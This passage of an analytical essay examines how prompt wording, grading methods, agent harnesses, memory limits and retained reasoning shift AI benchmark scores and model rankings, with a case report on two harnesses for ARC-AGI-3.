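Parupudi then compared each model with the one ranked just below it, using only the questions that were robust for both, and found almost no difference between them. In the standard configuration, gemma4-31b led llama3.3-70b by 176 questions, but only 75 questions were robust for both, and the two models differed on one of those. Five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results on their shared robust questions, four differed on one question, and the other two had differences that cancelled out. On average, fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the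 gap between neighbours.

This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it appears. The shared robust questions made up only 2% to 9% of the test, because a single bad configuration is enough to make a question fragile. If one model answers a question correctly in 25 of the 26 configurations and its rival in only 5, that is good evidence that the first model is better at it, but Parupudi's method excludes the question. The criterion also gets stricter with every configuration added. If a model were right 95% of the time in each configuration and its errors were independent, it would get only 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, of questions right in all 26. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why so few questions count as robust.

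Parupudi claims only that the robust questions can't establish the models' order, not that the models are equally capable. It would be fairer to compare two models by averaging their scores over all the configurations an evaluator considers reasonable and reporting how often the order changes. The reversals between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b are more convincing than the comparison on robust questions, because each model won by large margins in the formats that favoured it.

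Developers use small subsets of questions to save money, and methods for choosing a subset often favour questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 questions that did this best were fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for the whole set. A subset chosen this way may reproduce a ranking cheaply in one harness but be less reliable in another.

### How much of the effect is bad grading

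Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether large swings in score when prompts are reworded come from the models or from the grading. They ran seven models with 12 differently worded prompts and compared conventional scoring with a judge model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring. The standard deviation across prompts was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge.

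Model rankings also became more consistent across prompts. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA Diamond, where the prompt still affected the order. Human graders also checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions and found that the model was right on all 12 prompts or wrong on all 12 for only 52% of the questions.

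So bad grading explains much of the sensitivity on easy questions, but on hard ones the wording of the prompt can change whether the model finds the answer. On MATH, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions was about as stable as the judge model, so a judge isn't the only remedy for bad grading. A judge also needs its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that the wording of that prompt can affect the verdicts.

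### A condition for reversing the order of two models

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, give a test of whether an evaluator could reverse a ranking by choosing a different configuration. The evaluator first fixes a set of acceptable configurations, then runs models A and B in all of them. Let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N₋ the number in which B does. If either number is zero, no choice from the set can reverse the order. If both are above zero, the evaluator can put either model ahead by choosing the configuration. The share of configurations that go against the more common result is the smaller of the two numbers divided by the total number of configurations, so it is at most one half.

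Li and colleagues applied this to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five benchmarks related to safety. For four of the benchmarks, they used 48 configurations, varying the prompt, the temperature, the number of solved examples and the scoring method. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model that won less often in one pair still led in 23 of the 48 configurations. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the configurations produced all six possible rankings of the three models, so someone could have presented any of the three as the best by choosing a suitable configuration.

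Holding the scoring method constant sometimes stopped the order of the models from changing between configurations. On TruthfulQA, the order was the same in all 12 configurations that used likelihood scoring. On XSTest, it still changed under either scoring method.

The condition is exact, but it ignores the size of a lead. Most of the benchmarks had 295 questions, so a lead of one question, or 0.3 points, counts as much as a lead of 20 points. Two equally good models would often swap places by chance. A high share of reversals therefore shows that the evidence doesn't support a firm ranking, but not that the harness has a large effect.

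Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three standard packages with the same stated settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a span of 22.7 points.

Part of this spread arises because the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compares the likelihoods of full answers, Inspect compares those of the letters A to D, and HELM ranks the answers in its own joined format. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling is unlikely to explain much of the spread, since the standard error of a score near 60% on 300 questions is only about 3 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of the prompt, the scoring and other factors. It does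 show that the stated settings aren't enough to reproduce a score, and that readers also need the name and version of the package.

Bugs can have even larger effects. An early version of Li and colleagues' own harness cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the question. After they fixed this and seven other faults, one of the 612 scores changed by 51 points, although the average change for each model was under 4 points.

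### What may carry over to frontier models

Parupudi tested small open models, as did Li and colleagues, and neither claims that the effects would be the same size in the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues also tested larger versions of two of their models in four configurations. As Qwen went from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the gap between its best and worst scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 on XSTest but grew from 49.4 to 63.1 on TruthfulQA. Yi, the other model, showed the same pattern, so greater size evidently doesn't reduce every kind of sensitivity. The gap on TruthfulQA probably stayed so large because the four configurations included both scoring methods.

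Conflicts between scoring methods should matter less for published frontier scores, since evaluators normally grade what a finished chat model writes. Stronger models may also cope better with changes in wording. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports only minor differences between its own scores and published ones on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, despite different setups. Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs. These findings are reassuring about ordinary configurations but provide little evidence about unusual or faulty ones.

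Output limits are probably a greater problem for frontier models than for the small ones, because reasoning models write so much before they answer. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI had to exclude providers with lower limits. Closed models are less exposed to faulty third-party hosting, but the way an evaluator connects to a model can still affect its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

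Small effects can change a ranking when the leading models' scores are close. If one model scores 93% on GPQA Diamond and another 91%, they differ by four questions, which is well within the variation Epoch AI saw when it reran gpt-oss in a single configuration.

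## Experiments on agent tasks: one model, several harnesses

An agent depends on its harness at every step, so the harness can affect its score in more ways than on a fixed-question test. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 for GPT-5. These are maximum differences, which tend to grow as more harnesses are compared, so scores from two typical coding harnesses probably differ by less.

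In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for harness effects across a wider range of tasks. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts. On some benchmarks, they compared a specialised harness with HAL Generalist, which uses the same general-purpose prompts and tools on every benchmark.

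The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task selection, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. It may have scored higher partly because it did more work, since the generalist harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. According to the leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $506 with the specialised harness, SWE-agent, and $128 with the generalist harness, before any discount for cached text.

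On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 with SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse scored within two points of each other, but the GPT-5 run cost $171 and the Claude run cost $1,577.

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most combinations. On the leaderboard, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on the 50 coding tasks scored 54% and 68%. A 14-point difference between two harnesses could therefore be due to chance if each had only one run. The same uncertainty applies to their finding that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

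The logs also revealed faults in the harnesses. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The customer service benchmark's official harness gave models worked examples taken from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the results. A harness can therefore cause contamination even if the model never saw the test in training.

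### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
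- Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides the work between planning, acting and reviewing roles.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness on the harder questions.

| Model | Gap with errors counted as wrong (points) | Gap without attempts hit by the API fault (points) |
|---|---|---|
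| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, mostly in the two planning harnesses. Excluding the affected attempts is reasonable because the fault doesn't reflect a model's ability. But it arose when models fetched web pages, so the excluded attempts may have needed more web research than the rest. Opus's 28-point gap, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, may therefore be too large. GPT-5.5's six-point gap is weak evidence of any effect, because chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst scores.

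The harnesses also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had web search and a text editor. Only a comparison between the planning harnesses therefore isolates the effect of how they organise the work. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% with planner-then-executor, so that effect was about 11 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Within the Claude family, the gaps on the easier questions fit this prediction once the faulty attempts are excluded (25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus), but the gaps on the harder questions do not. Perhaps a harness matters most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do, which would be the harder questions for Opus. However, Starace switched off reasoning mode for every model to control costs, and a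 model that plans in its private reasoning may gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

### How a memory limit changes a score

The computer that runs a test can affect the score even when the harness software stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest limit. If resources had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01).

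Agents in these tests work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the computer's memory. The software that manages containers has one setting for how much memory to guarantee and another for how much a container can use before the software kills it. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic had used that amount for both settings. If the recommendation was 2 GB and the agent's program briefly needed 2.1 GB, the software would kill the container and the task would count as a failure, even if the agent was about to finish it. The official leaderboard's system lets containers briefly exceed the recommended amount, which is why Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

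Tripling the limits from the recommended amount reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Avoiding those errors can account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, which leaves more than 2 points with another cause. Anthropic attributes the remainder to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

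A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory.

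The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings. That threshold is sensible for Terminal-Bench, but the SWE-bench result suggests that the right one depends on the benchmark. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

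### Dividing the variance between model and harness

Knowing how far a harness moves one model's score isn't enough to tell whether harnesses matter more than models. For that, Zhang and colleagues propose a factorial comparison (every model in every harness) and divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

Total variance = model component + harness component + interaction

The model component is the variance among the models' average scores, where each model's scores are averaged across the harnesses. The harness component is the variance among the harnesses' average scores, where each harness's scores are averaged across the models. The interaction component is the remaining variance, which arises when changing the harness helps some models more than others.

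Zhang and colleagues cite four results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's page lists the same scores, each from a single run on 50 coding tasks.

| Model | SWE-agent (%) | HAL Generalist (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The model averages, 51 and 29, are each 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the model component is 11², or 121. The harness averages are each 17 points from that average, so the harness component is 17², or 289. The interaction component is zero because both models lost exactly 34 points with the generalist. The harness therefore accounts for 289 of the total of 410, or about 70%.

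The 70% is a rough estimate. If the four runs are treated as independent samples of tasks, the 34-point harness gap and the 22-point model gap each have a standard error of about 6 points. If the true harness gap were 6 points smaller and the true model gap 6 points larger, both would be 28 points and the two components would be equal. The estimate of zero interaction is even less certain, because the difference between the two models' losses has a standard error of about 13 points.

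Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which three models each attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses. Besides differences in error handling, the minimal harness keeps the whole conversation, while the improved one summarises older steps and retrieves relevant ones. The full one also checks the agent's work after each step.

| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
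|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

By the same method, the variance components are 16.67 for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for their interaction, so the harness accounts for 88% of the variance. The paper instead reports that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance. This ratio is the variance across harnesses, averaged over models, divided by the variance across models, averaged over harnesses. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio is (16.67 + 1.81) / (0.56 + 1.81).

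The design made a large harness share likely, because Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and built harnesses that differed in many ways. However, even without the weak minimal harness, the harness share is still 71%.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues claim that variance between harnesses is often at least as large as variance between models when the tasks are long enough to require tool use, error recovery and conversation management, and the models are leading ones of comparable ability. A factorial comparison that met both conditions and found more variance between models than between harnesses would count against the claim.

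Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores from February 2026 for models in three coding harnesses. Five of the models have scores in all three, which allows a rough comparison of the harnesses. Wizwand collects other people's results, so these figures are less reliable than the original report.

| Model | SWE-agent (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | OpenHands (%) |
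|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Here the model accounts for about 66% of the variance and the harness for 16%. The harness's share was much larger in the comparison with HAL Generalist, partly because that comparison set a general-purpose agent against one designed to repair code. A company choosing between coding harnesses would probably never consider HAL Generalist.

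The choice of models matters just as much. Without Claude Opus 4.5, which is well ahead of the others, the model's share of the variance falls from 66% to 10% and the harness's rises to 49%. On CORE-Bench Hard, adding a weak model lowers the harness's share. The leaderboard page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* gives scores of 44.4% with the specialised harness and 28.9% with the generalist, and *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* gives 26.7% and 11.1%. For these two models, the harness accounts for 43% of the variance. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* gives 11.1% and 8.9%, and adding that model reduces the harness's share to 19%.

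| Comparison | Model (%) | Harness (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models, specialised and general harness | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, two models, specialised and general harness | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| The same, with GPT-OSS-120B added | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, five models, three coding harnesses | 66 | 16 | 19 |
| The same, without Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 49 | 41 |
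| Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three models, three harnesses | 3 | 88 | 10 |

The Wizwand scores contradict the claim only if Opus 4.5 is comparable to the other four models. With Opus included, the average variance is 8.9 between models and 3.6 between harnesses. Without it, the figures are 2.5 and 4.5, which support the claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability, since the leaderboards that could supply one also depend on harnesses. They also have no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are. Until someone settles these questions, a defender of the claim can dismiss many unfavourable results by saying that the models weren't comparable.

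The paper's evidence from public leaderboards is weaker than its experiment. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard harness. But Anthropic makes both Opus and Claude Code, and one model's gain in its own developer's harness is weak evidence of how much other models would gain there. The figures also come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Zhang and colleagues concede that public harnesses differ in too many ways to show which part caused a gain.

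The harness matters less when a model can do nearly everything in the test. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) gave agents a simulated tax investigation that would take specialists weeks. With DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, two independent harnesses, OpenCode and micro-cc, scored 0.54 and 0.53 out of 1, while Claude Code and Codex scored zero. With Claude Opus 5.5, micro-cc and Claude Code both scored almost 1. A ceiling on the score would produce this pattern, though the size of the effect may not generalise from this one task.

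Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, followed by two models above 96%, all run in mini-SWE-agent. A better harness could add at most 3 points to the leader's score. OpenAI's audit also found serious faults in 16.4% of the tasks, so more than 13 of the leader's 97 points must come from faulty tasks. This would make the remaining differences hard to interpret.

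On current evidence, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice among closely matched leading models, particularly when some of the harnesses are poor or unsuited to the task. The evidence doesn't justify the wider claim that harnesses matter more than models, because adding or removing a single model can reverse the result.

### When a change of harness reverses a ranking

A large harness component doesn't change the order of models that share a harness, because it raises or lowers all their scores equally, but interaction between model and harness can. Suppose model A leads model B by g₁ points in one harness and g₂ in another, where a negative number means that B leads. A's average lead is d = (g₁ + g₂)/2. Interaction adds i = (g₁ − g₂)/2 to that lead in the first harness and subtracts it in the second. The order reverses between the two harnesses if |i| > |d|.

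On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o4-mini High scored 50% with SWE-agent and 2% with HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%, so o4-mini led by 4 points in one harness and trailed by 10 in the other. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction between model and harness contributes more variance than the model does, even if the interaction is a small part of the total. The model component is (d/2)², where d is the average gap between the models, and the interaction is (i/2)², where i is how far the gap in each harness differs from that average. Here d is 3 points and i is 7, which gives a model component of 2.25 and an interaction of 12.25, less than 3% of the total variance of 434.75. The 4-point lead amounts to two tasks in single runs, so it is poor evidence that o4-mini is better with SWE-agent.

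Chance also accounts for some of the reversals that Zhang and colleagues report. They compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order changed in six of nine cases. Three of these changes depend on a half-point lead, which is one task in one of the two runs. The change between Kimi and GLM is more convincing. Kimi led by 2.5 points in the improved harness and GLM led by 5 in the full one, and the order in each harness was the same in both runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-checking helps overconfident models most. This could explain why GLM gained 9 points from the full harness and Kimi only 1.5, but they didn't measure overconfidence.

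Two models also swap places in the Wizwand scores, which probably cover the full set of 500 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen3-Coder-Next by 5.4 points with SWE-agent but trails it by 2.7 points with mini-SWE-agent, where Sonnet scores lowest of the five models. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this reversal is better evidence than one on 50 tasks, but it is still not conclusive.

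Reversals may be less common when models differ more in ability. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of models stable. This is compatible with the reversals above, because a small interaction between model and harness can reverse a small average lead. A change of harness is most likely to reorder the closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard.

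When models run in different harnesses, the difference in harness alone can seem to reverse their ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 Medium by 22 points when both models used SWE-agent, and again when both used HAL Generalist. But someone who saw only Sonnet's 34% with HAL Generalist and GPT-5's 46% with SWE-agent would conclude that GPT-5 was 12 points better.

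## Case report: two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in two harnesses. The model's best scores were 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The tests followed a dispute that summer about how much of its earlier thinking a model should have access to during a test.

### Unfamiliar games, scored by the number of actions

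ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished.

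A model earns points by finishing levels in few actions, and thinking doesn't count as an action. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the model takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones and count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

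ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for official scores of commercial models, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers. It keeps the fully private set for its own competition.

### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. A model can therefore keep notes in its replies.

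ARC Prize had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then run them on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores from a harness engineered for particular games reflect its designers' ingenuity as well as the model's ability.

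This is a good argument against tuning a harness to the benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether a test should allow general memory features. The Duke harness let the model search its past actions with Python code, which would help with many tasks besides these games.

Models did very badly in the minimal harness at first, with a best score of 0.50% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Formatting errors probably weren't the main problem, since the Duke result shows that a model could play through the same interface. The analysis prompted OpenAI to look more closely at how its newer model was playing.

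### Retained reasoning and compaction

That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, attributed much of the model's poor play to two features of the official harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out privately that a blue square opens a door, and replies only with a move towards the square. On the next turn it can see the grid and its earlier move, but not the reasoning behind the move. Because it didn't write the rule in its reply, it has to work it out again. Retaining the reasoning saves the model from repeating it and makes it easier to follow a plan over many moves.

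The second feature was a limit on the visible history. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 grids. ARC Prize mentions a level on which people need about 50 actions. A model that took as many actions would no longer see its first moves, or any notes it had written alongside them, by the time it finished. With compaction, the summary can preserve the rules the model has learned.

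Losing old messages is probably more damaging here than in software repair, because a player without tools has no files to reread. The rules from the early levels disappear first, and the later levels, which carry most of the points, depend on them.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with and without the two features. With them, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

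The result comes from the model's own developer and covers only 25 games. A game's score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average score p over n games is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). If the games are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most about 12 points. The 25-point gain is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two features, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

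### Comparing 38.3% with 30.2%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set the official record five days before OpenAI's article. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16%. The model was tested only at high reasoning effort because time was short. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* then compared this score with OpenAI's 38.3%. It explained that the harnesses differed but didn't mention that the games also differed.

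| Model | Games | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2 |

The comparable score to Opus 5's 30.2% is GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is 22.4 points lower. Nobody has published a score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with the two features enabled, and the public result isn't enough to estimate it. If the features multiplied the semi-private score by 2.88, as they did the public score, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 22.5%, below Opus 5. If they added the same 25 points as on the public games, it would score 32.8%, above Opus 5. Even with a published score, the comparison would be fair only if Opus 5 could also use its own developer's memory features.

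ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the semi-private games significantly more difficult, while a November 2026 copy of ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public set as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores fit the paper's account, but one model's results are a poor basis for converting scores between the sets.

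### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra avoids most of these problems because it used the same model and the same semi-private games in both harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column of the table below shows the difference between the two harnesses' scores.

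| Effort | Standard score (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score (%) | Provider Adapter cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
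| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best score, and the two scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores were 36 to 81 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

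Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter, where scores were so close to 100% that effort had little room to make a difference. That 3-point difference is equivalent to less than two of the 55 games, so it is no evidence that high effort works better than maximum effort.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but by the same calculation as before, the standard error of this difference is at most about 8 points, so the 17.7-point gap is probably not just chance. ARC Prize doesn't explain the gap, but it may arise because a model with reasoning switched off does its working in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model at low effort does a little private thinking, which the harness discards.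 Comparing the length of the visible notes at the two settings would be a simple check.

The results with no reasoning effort also bear on the question that OpenAI's experiment left open. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to retain, so its 61.5-point gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. At the other effort levels, retained reasoning may also have contributed.

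The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Its six runs cost about $118,000, against $240,000 for the Standard harness. Its cost fell steadily as effort rose, probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer actions, and each action requires another request to the model. ARC Prize also reports that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. The 80 public and semi-private games and six effort levels make 480 combinations, so this figure leaves out most of the games that Astra struggled with in the Standard harness.

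At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this effectively human parity. Astra's scores in the Standard harness wouldn't support that claim.

### Whether the Standard harness changed

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake too and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That comparison is fair only if the Standard harness stayed the same from July to September.

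The foundation had rewritten the prompt shortly before to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from around the beginning of June. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Scores from before and after the rewrite are not strictly comparable, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra all came after it.

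ARC Prize's September report mentions no further change. It says the Standard harness shows the model its own visible notes but not its private reasoning, which matches what OpenAI found in July. The software is open source, so publishing the exact version used for each score would show whether anything else changed.

The budget raises a more serious doubt. ARC Prize had a limit of $10,000 per run, and in June it also announced a maximum cost per game. All 12 Astra runs exceeded $10,000, and the Standard run at maximum effort cost about $475 per game. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000, so ARC Prize evidently made an exception for Astra. If the limit cut short any of GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a larger budget. A larger budget alone is unlikely to explain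 a 55-point gain, but the two tests may not have been as closely matched as TNW assumed.

### What each harness measures

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models that have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. Astra wrote its notes partly in a compact notation it invented. One note recorded the turn, Astra's position on the grid, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Outsiders can read these notes to see what information the model had at each step, but the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

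The same interface can still affect models unequally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything down. The Decoder also says it is unresolved whether ARC Prize connected to GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, even the official comparison with Opus 5 put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

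OpenAI argues that a test should match how a model is trained and used. ChatGPT and Codex both keep earlier reasoning and compact long conversations, so the Standard harness measures a configuration that users of those products don't normally encounter. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's view, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

But if each developer supplies its own memory features, a comparison can't separate the model from those features. OpenAI looked into the harness because its model had done badly. A developer has much less reason to look when its model does surprisingly well, so bad results are more likely to be investigated. OpenAI's advice to compare models using the settings from its own products could be sound and still favour OpenAI.

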